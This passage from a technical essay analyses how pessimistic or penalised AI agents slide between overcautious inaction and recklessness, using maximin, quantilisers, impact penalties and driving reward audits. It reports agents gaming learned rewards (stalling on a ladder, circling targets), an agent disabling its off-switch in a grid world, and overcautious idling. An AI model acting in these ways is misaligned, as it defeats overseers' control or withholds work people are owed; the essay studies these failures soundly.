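Asking helps most near the value of p at which the robot would otherwise switch from delivering to doing nothing. If asking lowers utility by 0.1, the robot delivers without asking when p is below about 12%, asks when p is between 12% and 87.5%, and does nothing above that. If its probabilities are accurate, the share of boxes it delivers drops from 100% to 88% at the first threshold, declines gradually to 12.5% as p rises, and drops to zero at the second. Without the option to ask, the share would drop from 100% to zero at a single threshold.

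### Preparing for the worst candidate

Some designers want an uncertain agent to be more careful than the average would make it. *Maximin* planning finds the lowest expected utility of each option under any candidate, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Here the robot can choose between the direct route, with its 1% risk of breaking the vase, and the slower route from the first section, which is worth 0.8 and has a 0.1% risk:

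| Cost of a broken vase | Direct route | Slower route | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0 |
| *Worst of these three* | 0.10 | **0.71** | 0 |
| 1,000 | −9.00 | −0.20 | 0 |
| *Worst of all four* | −9.00 | −0.20 | **0** |

With three candidates, the robot takes the slower route. Adding a fourth, much more pessimistic candidate makes it choose the null action, regardless of how probable that candidate is. A robot that averaged over the candidates, giving the fourth a probability of 1% and splitting the rest equally among the other three, would value the slower route at 0.74 and keep working.

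There is still a threshold. If the cost under the fourth candidate were 799 instead of 1,000, the robot would take the slower route, and at 801 it would do nothing. Its behaviour depends on the most extreme candidate in the set, which probably has the least evidence behind it.

The robot chooses the null action only if every other option scores below it under at least one candidate, though not necessarily the same candidate for each option. Suppose one candidate gives most weight to vases and scores the direct route at −0.5 and the slower one at 0.65. Another gives most weight to speed and scores them at 0.8 and −0.2. Delivering the box by one of the routes scores higher than doing nothing under both candidates, but the better route differs between them. Each route therefore has a negative worst case, and the robot stays put.

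A robot can avoid this deadlock if it can commit to a random choice. If it tosses a coin between the two routes, its expected score is 0.075 under the first candidate and 0.3 under the second, both above zero. By the minimax theorem of game theory, when random choices are allowed, the null action has the best worst-case score only if no option scores higher than doing nothing under some weighted average of the candidates. The candidate with a penalty of 1,000 meets this condition by itself, so randomising doesn't help when that candidate is included.

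All of this assumes that doing nothing scores zero under every candidate. If the box might contain medicine, doing nothing could score −5 under one candidate, and the robot in the table would take the slower route.

### Inverse reward design and the choice of zero

Inverse reward design (2017) was an early application of worst-case planning to uncertainty about a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer writes a reward function with certain training environments in mind. A written function is likely, given the reward the designer really intends, to the extent that it produces good behaviour in those environments:

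P(written reward, given intended reward) ∝ exp(k × intended reward earned in training)

The number k measures how competent the agent assumes the designer is. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible intended function from the written one.

In one example, a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training map contains none. Any reward for lava, high or low, would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the designer's reward function gives the robot no evidence about how lava should be rewarded. Some of the reward functions the robot considers possible will therefore penalise lava heavily, and a robot that plans for the worst of them will go around lava.

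On test maps that were 5% lava, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The task was much harder when a classifier first labelled each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

Worst-case planning does not have to cause paralysis if one option is good under every candidate goal. In another test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot headed for the lava, while the cautious one went to the real target, which both sensors identified correctly.

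The robot's caution depends partly on whether it assumes the worst case once for a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one patch of rock and one of sand. One candidate scores them at −1 and +2, and the other at +2 and −1. The whole route is worth 1 under either candidate, so a robot that judges whole routes will take it. A robot that judges each step separately assumes −1 for both patches, for a total of −2, although no candidate gives both patches a negative score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the step-by-step version avoided failures more reliably. They suspect the reason was their limited sample of candidates, which might not include one that gave every kind of ground a low score.

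The choice of zero point for each candidate also has a large effect on what the agent does. Adding a constant to one candidate never changes how it ranks the options, but it can change which candidate gives each option its lowest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if one of two actions scores zero under every candidate, a maximin agent will choose it unless the other scores above zero under every candidate. In the vase example, the agent favours the null action in this way because the designer set its score to zero.

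Suppose the designer instead gives the slower route a score of zero under every candidate and measures the other options against it. The preferences within each of the four candidates stay the same:

| Cost of a broken vase | Direct route | Slower route | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.78 |
| 50 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 90 | −0.61 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 1,000 | −8.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| *Worst* | −8.80 | **0** | −0.78 |

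The robot now takes the slower route, even though it still considers the extreme candidate goal that previously stopped it. Its earlier, overly cautious choice therefore came from the reference point as well as the pessimism.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. When the robot is very unsure, using its initial state as the reference point makes it stay where it is, while using its typical behaviour in training makes it fall back on something familiar. Typical behaviour worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on the method, still lists worst cases per state, worst cases per route and comparison with a reference point as alternatives.

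Under any of these choices, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that the agent will have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Buying less protection

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production and transport, have a similar problem with excessive caution. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) study optimisation problems in which many of the numbers are uncertain. An older method protected a plan against every number taking its worst value at once. Their method lets the planner choose a number Γ, and protects the plan fully against any Γ of the numbers going wrong together. The price of robustness is the performance the planner gives up for this protection.

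Suppose a robot is considering a round of 100 deliveries. Each is worth 1 on the best estimate, but could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If Γ of them turn out as badly as possible, the round is worth 100 − 2Γ. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of doing worse than that is at most exp(−Γ²/200):

| Γ | Protected value of the round | Probability of doing worse |
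|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | at most 14% |
| 30 | 40 | at most 1.1% |
| 40 | 20 | at most 0.03% |
| 100 | −100 | none |

A robot set for complete protection stays at home and gives up expected earnings of 100. At Γ = 40 it sets out, and the chance that it earns less than 20 is at most 0.03%. At Γ = 50 it is indifferent between setting out and staying at home, but the designer can set Γ well below 50 and still have strong protection.

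This result depends mainly on the errors being independent. If the designer has written one wrong value for a broken vase, all 100 deliveries are wrong in the same direction, and the probabilities in the table no longer apply. Uncertainty about a goal often involves a shared error like this.

Another compromise keeps every candidate in play but lets large gains outweigh small losses. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, worry that strict maximin could become too inflexible for a system with dozens of objectives. They pass the score x on each objective through a curve before adding the results together. One version, in its simplest form, is

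f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Under this rule, a gain of about 4.6 on one objective offsets a loss of 1 on another. Offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 190 million, so the rule is almost as strict as maximin for serious losses. Under maximin, no gain elsewhere would offset either loss.

Smith and colleagues keep f(0) = 0 so that the agent can compare each action with doing nothing, which they value at zero. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also preserves the advantage of doing nothing. An action that gains 3 on one objective and loses 1 on another has a total of 2 before f is applied and about −0.33 afterwards.

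### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes the agent from the first section, which plans for the worst case among its most probable world-models and can defer to a mentor. The combined probability of those models must exceed β, the agent's pessimism setting. The models can differ on which actions earn reward, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

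Suppose a robot has four models:

| Model | Probability | Value of delivering | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 8% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

At β = 0.89, the robot considers only the first two models, and delivering has a worst case of 0.7. At β = 0.91, it also considers the third, so the worst case of delivering falls to 0 and the robot prefers to wait. This small change in β makes the robot switch from acting to waiting, just as a small change in a penalty would.

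At each step, the agent decides whether to let the mentor act. It randomly picks a world-model and a model of how the mentor behaves, according to the probabilities it assigns them, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the next action.

If the robot is sure the mentor would deliver the box, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it hands over about 22% of its decisions at β = 0.91. Once the mentor delivers a box and earns a reward, the robot can rule out the third model, which predicted zero. If the other models predicted the reward equally well, the first two now have a combined probability of 98%. The robot then starts delivering by itself and hands over only about 3.5% of its decisions.

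The agent also defers to its mentor whenever its best worst case is zero. This happens if every policy, including waiting, has zero value under at least one model the agent still considers. A plain maximin agent would then have no basis for choosing and might well do nothing. The inactive version of AIXI in Leike and Hutter's proof stays idle because it never gets evidence against its pessimistic beliefs, whereas here the mentor supplies that evidence.

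Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run and with probability 1, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

They also prove a safety result for events that have never happened before. For each such event, the agent's models include a variant of the true world in which everything is normal until the event happens, and then all rewards are zero for ever. This is like the "hell" that makes AIXI inactive, but here it protects people. As long as the agent takes this variant seriously, causing the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. If w is the initial probability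 of the variant, the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time without the mentor choosing the action is at most

(1 − β) / w

If w is one in a million, β = 0.95 gives a bound of 50,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first could raise the agent's confidence in the true model, so that a lower β would be enough.

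The theorem doesn't require a definition of a bad event, so it covers catastrophes that the designer can't describe. For the same reason, it also covers welcome events, such as a cure for a disease or the robot's first delivery to a new building. A very pessimistic agent will probably leave these for the mentor to cause first. As in the pot of gold example, the agent would pass up something good, but here the mentor can obtain it.

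The guarantees also require the true world to be among the agent's models, and real rewards to stay above some positive minimum. They put no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the mentor's standard, which is low if the mentor is timid. The full agent is impractical to compute except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its benefits. They also mention experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which preparing for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

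### Quantilisers and the difficult middle range

A *quantiliser* limits how hard an agent optimises without making it plan for the worst case. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes quantilisers as an error-tolerant design by Jessica Taylor. The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if, for example, an ordinary person were doing the task. A q-quantiliser ranks the actions by utility, then samples from the top fraction q of that distribution. At q = 1 it copies the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

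A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If actions' hidden costs are never negative, the quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the person whose behaviour it is based on. For example, if the person causes a disaster once in a million tasks, a 0.1-quantiliser would be expected to cause one at most once in 100,000.

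The same limit applies to doing nothing. Suppose people deliver the box 98% of the time and do nothing 2% of the time. When a broken vase costs 99, delivering ranks first, and when it costs 101, doing nothing ranks first:

| q | Boxes delivered at a cost of 99 | Boxes delivered at a cost of 101 | Limit on expected hidden cost, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | same |
| 0.5 | 100% | 96% | 2 times |
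| 0.1 | 100% | 80% | 10 times |
| 0.05 | 100% | 60% | 20 times |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 50 times |

At q = 0.1, raising the cost of a vase from 99 to 101 loses a fifth of the deliveries instead of all of them. Entropy regularisation also uses randomness to soften the jump, but it responds to the size of the difference in value, whereas a quantiliser depends only on the ranking. The 0.1-quantiliser would therefore still deliver 80% of the boxes if a vase really cost 10,000. Its protection against timidity also depends on the base distribution. If people did nothing 15% of the time, it would always do nothing when a vase cost 101.

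A quantiliser and Cohen and Hutter's pessimist each have a setting, q and β respectively, that controls how conservative they are. In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Stuart Armstrong asks how to choose it. At one extreme, both agents maximise the written utility function. At the other, the quantiliser picks actions at random from its base distribution and the pessimist is completely conservative. Armstrong expects moving away from either extreme to improve results by the designer's real values, but he sees no principled way to choose a setting in between.

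He imagines two possible worlds. In one, the best setting is close to a point beyond which the results collapse. In the other, the results are much the same over a wide range, and the safe settings extend well past that point. The settings that work in one world may all fail in the other, and the designer may not know which world is real. For example, a quantiliser might need q above 0.1 in a world with many harmful actions that exploit flaws in the written goal, but below 0.02 in a world where useful actions are rare, so no value suits both. And if the only way to score well on the written goal is to do damage, no setting will give good results.

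An agent's scores come from the written goal, so they need not show a collapse in what the designer really wants. A harmful exploit can score only slightly more than an honest success. This answers a commenter on Armstrong's post, who objected that an agent has to score actions before ranking them, so a critical value should show up as a large gap between scores.

Armstrong considers β even harder to interpret than q. Cohen and Hutter's informal guide is that a 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain to be real. This describes the agent's behaviour but doesn't help a designer decide whether 99% is the right level for a given task. In Armstrong's example, an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Leaving the button alone is right if it starts a launch but disastrous if it cancels one, so the designer can't choose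 a safe value of β without knowing what the button does.

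## Experiments with simulated agents

A designer who can't tell which settings are dangerous can try them in a simulation, where a reckless agent does no real harm. Researchers have done this with impact penalties, rewards learned from people, and agents that can run out of resources. However, most of these agents have to learn what to do, and they may learn the wrong policy even when their reward function is right.

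### Two reasons for doing nothing

An agent may stay idle because that is the best policy for its reward function, or because training failed to find a better one. If idleness is the best policy, the designer has to change the reward function. If training failed, the reward function may be fine, as it was for the Lerpa player that kept playing only after being forced to play 200 hands.

Suppose the vase robot doesn't know how risky its route is. It delivers boxes, keeps a running average of its reward per delivery, and stops for good if the average falls below zero. When the penalty for breaking a vase is 50, the expected reward per delivery is 0.50, so stopping is a mistake. But if the robot breaks a vase in any of its first 49 deliveries, its running average falls below zero and it stops. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99^49, or 39%.

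| Cost of a broken vase (C) | Actual value of delivering | Chance that the first broken vase stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 63% |

A large group of these robots would deliver fewer and fewer boxes as C rose, with no sudden drop at C = 100. They would also err towards inaction. If C is 200, a robot that wrongly keeps delivering will eventually break enough vases to learn that it should stop. But a robot that has wrongly stopped delivering learns nothing more. Designers usually counter this bias by making agents take some random actions during training.

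To find out why an agent is idle, researchers can calculate the best policy exactly if the simulated world is small enough. In a larger world, they can take any policy that completes the task, such as a recording of a person playing, and score it with the agent's reward function. If it scores higher than doing nothing, the agent is idle because training failed.

### Grid worlds

A *grid world* is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues used several to test relative reachability, the penalty for making states harder to reach. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for ever, and a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere less harmful. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move.

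Each agent trained for 10,000 attempts. The experiments used eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300, and the results were averaged over 20 random starting points for the training. Without a penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner. With a relative reachability or attainable utility preservation penalty, it almost always took the longer route.

Krakovna and colleagues reported only the best weight for each penalty, so these results show that a good weight exists but not how wide the range of good weights is. The highest weights they tried could easily have stopped an agent from pursuing its goal. An action that lowers average reachability by 0.2 incurs a penalty of 2 at a weight of 10, but 60 at a weight of 300, which is more than the goal is worth. They also picked the best weight using a hidden score that measured what the designer really wanted, and someone building a real robot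 would not have that score.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five grid worlds and varied the penalty weight λ. They trained each agent for 6,000 attempts of up to 20 steps and ran 50 trials. The agent earned 1 for finishing its task. If it caused a particular kind of damage, they subtracted 2 from its final score, but the agent did not observe this deduction. An agent therefore scored 1 for finishing without the damage, 0 for doing nothing, and −1 for finishing but causing the damage.

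When λ is above 1, the penalty for finishing outweighs the reward, so doing nothing is the best policy for the objective these agents were given, and more training wouldn't get them to the goal. When λ was small, agents in a world with a crate began to push it into a corner. The default λ was 0.67, so raising it by half would produce an agent that never finished.

In one of the five worlds, the agent will shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and it can reach the goal only by disabling it. The right behaviour is to accept the shutdown and leave the task unfinished. The learning agent did this only when λ was above 1, the same range in which it was useless in the crate world, so no single weight gave the right behaviour in both. A second version of the agent calculated the penalty better, using a perfect model of the world and comparing outcomes nine steps ahead, and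 it behaved correctly in all five worlds at λ = 0.67.

The discount factor γ also affected the agents' performance. Suppose an agent's only auxiliary goal is to reach a certain square and stay there. Compared with standing still, each step away from that square reduces the reward the agent could get from the goal by a fraction 1 − γ. This reduction is 0.4% at γ = 0.996, where the penalty for the step is about 0.003, and 50% at γ = 0.5, where the penalty is 0.335. The larger penalty exceeds the 0.33 that remains of the reward for finishing, so a low γ can make standing still the best policy. Turner and colleagues found that low values did penalise movement heavily. Performance also fell as γ approached 1, because the agents needed more experience to learn the values of their auxiliary goals.

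Turner and colleagues also compared seven agent designs, including an ordinary agent with no penalty, in all five worlds. The agent failed to achieve the best outcome in 10 of the 35 combinations. In all 10 it did something harmful, such as bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch or putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and none of the failures was inaction. The penalty weights were chosen because agents were known to work at them, so the comparison didn't test what happens when the weight is wrong. The results do suggest that a badly designed penalty with a sensible weight is more likely to produce a harmful agent than an idle one.

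These experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest. The learning agents stored a separate value for every state and action, which is impossible for a language model or a robot with a camera. Each world contained one kind of damage and very few ways to finish the task, so an agent had few options between working and standing still. The researchers set the rewards and penalties by hand, which determined where the thresholds were. Such experiments can show that a threshold exists, but not how close the rewards and penalties in a real system are likely to be to one.

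### SafeLife

In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended attainable utility preservation from these small boards to SafeLife, a larger game built on a cellular automaton. Such an automaton is a grid in which each cell lives or dies at every step depending on its neighbours. A small disturbance can spread and destroy a whole pattern, so an agent that walks carelessly can do a lot of damage.

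*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated article from Weights & Biases, which makes experiment-tracking software, describes agents trained on three SafeLife tasks with different penalty weights. The numbers beside its charts (19, 22 and 12) are probably counts of training runs. If so, few settings can have been repeated many times.

In one task, agents had to remove patterns. While the penalty weight was low, changing it had little effect on how much they removed or damaged. At a weight of about 0.35, the agents removed far less, and damage dropped to almost nothing because they had stopped attempting the task. Weights & Biases found no setting in between that gave both good performance and safety.

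The claim predicts this kind of abrupt change, but the best policy for the stated reward can't fully explain it. Just above a penalty weight of 0.35, the agents did less of the task before they became any safer. This is never the best policy, because the policy learned at a lower weight does more of the task with no more damage, so it scores higher at any penalty weight. If the training penalty matched the damage that the company measured, training must have failed to find the best policy in this range.

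At higher penalty weights, it is harder to tell why the agents gave up. If an agent could remove patterns without causing damage, it would never incur the penalty, so no weight could make doing nothing the better choice. But if every method of removal causes some damage, a high enough weight makes doing nothing the best policy.

In a second task, the agent has to create patterns in marked squares without disturbing others nearby. Here the trade-off was more gradual. Agents achieved a fairly high reward or low damage, but not both. Weights & Biases scored them with the formula

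score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1,000) − 200 × side effects

where length is the number of steps taken. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero. Every trained agent scored less than that. If reward and side effects both range from 0 to 1, completing half the task earns 37.5, and side effects of just 0.19 are enough to cancel this.

An idle agent would have scored higher than all the trained ones, but inaction still wasn't the best policy for this score. An agent that completed half the task and damaged nothing would score at least 37.5, though none of the trained agents learned such a policy. Someone who looked only at the trained agents might therefore wrongly conclude that doing nothing was the best an agent could do on this task.

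The designers had also lowered the discount factor, γ, to 0.97 for this task to stop agents from giving up. Agents that are still exploring tend to create a pattern and then destroy it by accident. Suppose creating a pattern earns 1 and destroying it 20 steps later loses 1. At γ = 0.97, the two events together are worth 1 − 0.97^20, or 0.46, so the agent has a reason to try. At γ = 0.999, they are worth only 0.02, and any penalty larger than that would make it better not to start. An agent that discounts the future less can therefore be less active, because it gives almost full weight to its own future mistakes.

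In the third task, navigation, the agents neither became safe nor stopped acting. The agent has to reach an exit, and can go through a region of fragile green patterns or one of sturdy yellow patterns that repair themselves. Weights & Biases varied both the penalty weight and the discount factor, γ, which had only a weak effect on the overall score. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but it remained substantial. The agents didn't reliably learn to take the yellow route at any setting, and penalties can't make an agent choose the safe option if it hasn't learned to tell which option is safe.

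### Rewards learned from people

In a 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback rather than set by hand. Marklund and colleagues use two of these games to illustrate their argument about confusing means with ends.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded it for being at the top of the ladder, because people who saw it there expected it to succeed. Completing the level would end the game and stop all further reward. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. This earned it reward from the learned function but no points in the game.

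As in the three-state example, a small misplaced reward is enough to stop the agent from finishing. If finishing earns 1 and ends the game, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, waiting on the ladder forever for a reward of x per step is worth 100x, so the agent prefers to wait if x is above 0.01.

These agents stalled because stalling earned high rewards under their learned reward functions. Longer training would probably have made them stall more reliably. However, Ibarz and colleagues were not testing small perturbations, so we can't tell from the games whether the stalling began suddenly at some value of x. *Private Eye* is also a less clear example, because the agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward function also gave reward for nearly catching him, which is a separate fault.

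Misplaced rewards can also keep an agent busy, as with the imagined AI therapist. Marklund and colleagues mention a simulated boat from 2016 that went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing a lap, and a simulated bicycle from 1998 that circled its destination. Whether the agent stalls or rushes about depends on what it has to do to keep collecting the misplaced reward. In one game, the agent can collect it by standing on a ladder, while the boat has to keep moving.

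### A small change to a language model's rewards

Xu tested sensitivity to small changes more directly, using a language model with about 72 billion parameters that can also process images. Three reward models scored its answers, one each for prompts about safety, human values and general topics. Xu trained two copies on the same data, and the only difference was a slight change to the safety reward model. The copies performed very differently on a range of safety and human-values tests unlike the training data.

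A third copy was trained with the original reward models but without about 200 prompts that people had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. It also performed very differently from the first. Helping and refusing probably earn similar rewards on these prompts, so Xu's theorem about near-ties gives a reason to expect them to matter more than most. Leaving out 200 clear-cut prompts instead would have been a useful comparison.

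The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of the theory. Xu calls the change to the reward model slight but gives no figure to compare with the bound of ε/(1 − γ). Because the experiment used only two versions of the reward model, it also can't show whether the behaviour jumped or changed gradually between them. Xu notes that random sampling of the training data can cause runs to diverge, so training the first copy twice would have shown how much of the difference came from chance. Two different training programs did produce models with similar final performance, which suggests that chance wasn't the whole explanation.

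The results also don't show whether errors lead to inaction, because a model's safety score can rise when it refuses more requests or when it answers them more carefully. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical testing.

### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent can become more cautious or more reckless without any change to its reward function. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that start with a limited budget. Rewards add to the budget, losses reduce it, and an agent must stop permanently when its budget reaches zero. They calculate the best policies exactly instead of training agents, so failed training can't explain the agents' behaviour.

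The budget gives the agent a reason to be cautious, because running out means losing all future rewards. But it also gives the agent a reason to be reckless, since the agent can never lose more than it has and so ignores the part of a large loss that exceeds its budget.

In their main example, an AI assistant wants to satisfy its user, and the conversation ends if the user's satisfaction falls to zero. It can reply in three ways:

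| Reply | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Average effect if satisfaction is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But if satisfaction is 10 and only one reply remains, the assistant chooses the extremely detailed answer, because in the worst case it loses 10 instead of 100. In the final round, it chooses the extremely detailed answer whenever satisfaction is below 50 and the moderate answer above that.

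Changing the value of the bad outcome from −100 to −1,000 has no effect on an assistant that can lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that the designer has to reward the alternative instead. In this case, raising the reward for a neutral reaction from 1 to more than 9 would make the assistant ask a question, because only the question leads to a neutral reaction. If every alternative could also lead to the bad outcome, the researchers could not guarantee a solution of this kind.

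In a long conversation, the same assistant becomes very cautious. Suppose satisfaction is 10 and the assistant wants to raise it to 21, so that it can survive one bad moderate answer. One extremely detailed answer and one question have a 95% chance of doing this. Eleven questions are certain to do it, but they take nine more rounds, in which moderate answers would have earned about 7 each. If we ignore later risks, asking eleven questions is the better plan only if the conversation lasts more than about 180 rounds. In the exact calculations by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the assistant similarly gives up the risky answer when the conversation's length reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

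An assistant that asks eleven questions in a row would seem timid to the user, but its reward for each reaction is the same as in the short conversation, where it was reckless. The difference in behaviour comes from the conversation's expected length and how close the assistant is to being cut off. With a large enough budget, neither factor matters, and the assistant gives the moderate answer every time. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found a similar pattern in a randomly generated problem with ten possible actions.

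Their simplest example offers two coins. The silver one always pays $1, while the gold one wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player who starts with $1 and has to stop when the money runs out can expect to finish with these amounts, if every later choice is the best one:

| Rounds | Silver coin first | Gold coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

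Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the three-round and ten-round games to five language models that were current in early 2025. All five chose the silver coin in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three models designed to reason at length correctly chose gold, and the other two chose silver. The reasoning models also chose silver when the researchers told them to answer quickly.

Less thinking may make a model more cautious, but a model that ignored the budget would also choose the silver coin, because its average payout is higher ($1 compared with zero). The researchers say the test was too small to be statistically significant. Even a correct choice is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the silver coin in the ten-round game, but it had calculated that the gold coin was worth zero in the last round, when a player with $1 left would gain $4.50 on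 average by choosing it.

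## Evidence from driving systems and language models

Designers of self-driving cars and chatbots have to decide how bad a crash or a harmful answer is compared with a wasted trip or an unanswered question. For driving, we can check some of these decisions against how often human drivers crash.

### Crash penalties in driving research

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Bradley Knox and four colleagues, examines reward functions from 19 papers on training simulated cars by reinforcement learning. The team studied ten of the papers in detail, and nine of those gave enough information to calculate how much crash risk is acceptable under the reward function.

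The calculation compares three trips. The car reaches its destination, crashes halfway there, or stays parked. If G is the total reward for a trip, the indifference point is the probability of success p that satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

At that point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and covers half of another trip before crashing. So

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

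In one paper, a car learns to cross a junction. It earns 1 for getting across, and loses 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. Waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1, crossing in four seconds scores 0.8, and crashing halfway scores −10.1. Setting off and waiting therefore have the same expected score when the chance of crossing safely is 83.5%. To maximise its expected score, the car should set off as long as it crashes in fewer than about one in six attempts. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, the indifference point is 0.11 km per collision. A higher figure would mean a stricter reward function.

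The strictest of the nine reward functions has an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. (The paper's appendix lists the total reward for a crash as −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, and the 1.02 km figure follows from the second value.) Seven of the nine score crashing halfway through a trip higher than staying parked, so under them a car should set off even if it is certain to crash halfway.

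A rough estimate by Knox and colleagues implies that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash about once every 2,000 km. The strictest of the nine reward functions would accept a driver that crashes 2,000 times as often. By this test, all nine are too reckless rather than too timid, though the team says one of them, from a racing game, shouldn't be held to road standards. The figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, but those assumptions are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 2,000.

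Many of these reward functions encourage reckless driving because they reward progress along the way. One, from the driving simulator CARLA, gives a point for every metre. A crash that wrecks the car loses 0.00002 points for the damage and 2 for leaving the lane. Crashing halfway through a 1 km trip scores 501, compared with zero for staying parked. To make the car even as cautious as the drunk teenager, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 2 million points.

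Other reward functions penalise standing still. In one paper, a parked car scores −3,711, mainly because it never reaches its target speed, while a car that crashes halfway scores 175. Doing nothing has no built-in advantage here, unlike in the vase example.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) find in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that designers often set the crash penalty by hand, and that its meaning depends heavily on the size of the other rewards. They warn that a car stuck behind an obstacle may crash into it if the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. With the junction rewards above and no time limit, the waiting penalties would exceed the collision penalty after 200 seconds.

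### Why researchers keep crash penalties low

A realistic penalty can stop a beginner from learning to drive. Knox and colleagues discuss the argument that a car with a large crash penalty may correctly learn that its current driving is too dangerous, and then get stuck not moving. The junction rewards show how large this effect can be:

| How often the car crashes | Penalty above which waiting is better |
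|---|---|
| 1 in 10 crossings | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 179 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,799 |
| 1 in 100,000 (about the drunk teenager's rate) | about 180,000 |

If the designer set the penalty at 180,000 from the start, a car that still crashed in one crossing out of ten would do better to wait at the junction. Like the Lerpa player, it would then stop gathering the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the car improves.

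Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. This tuning would probably remove most of the timid reward functions before publication and leave many of the reckless ones, because a car that never sets off fails the first test run, while one that crashes far more often than a teenage driver may look fine in a short simulation. The audit therefore doesn't show that designers rarely write timid reward functions.

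The audit also tests only whether the car should set off. A reward function that makes the car reckless about starting a trip can still make it timid in the middle of one. In one of the seven reckless cases, the car earns its speed in km/h at each step of a tenth of a second, and loses 100 for each step in which it overlaps the oncoming lane. Suppose a parked van blocks the road, and passing it at 60 km/h means overlapping the oncoming lane for three seconds. The car loses a net 40 per step for 30 steps, or 1,200 in total, and earns this back within two seconds of normal driving.

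That calculation, like the audit, ignores discounting. The paper trained its car with a discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, which gives it a planning horizon of only about a second. At this discount factor, stopping behind the van is better than passing it if the overlap would last 0.9 seconds or more. At exactly 0.9 seconds, lowering the penalty from 100 to 97 would make passing better.

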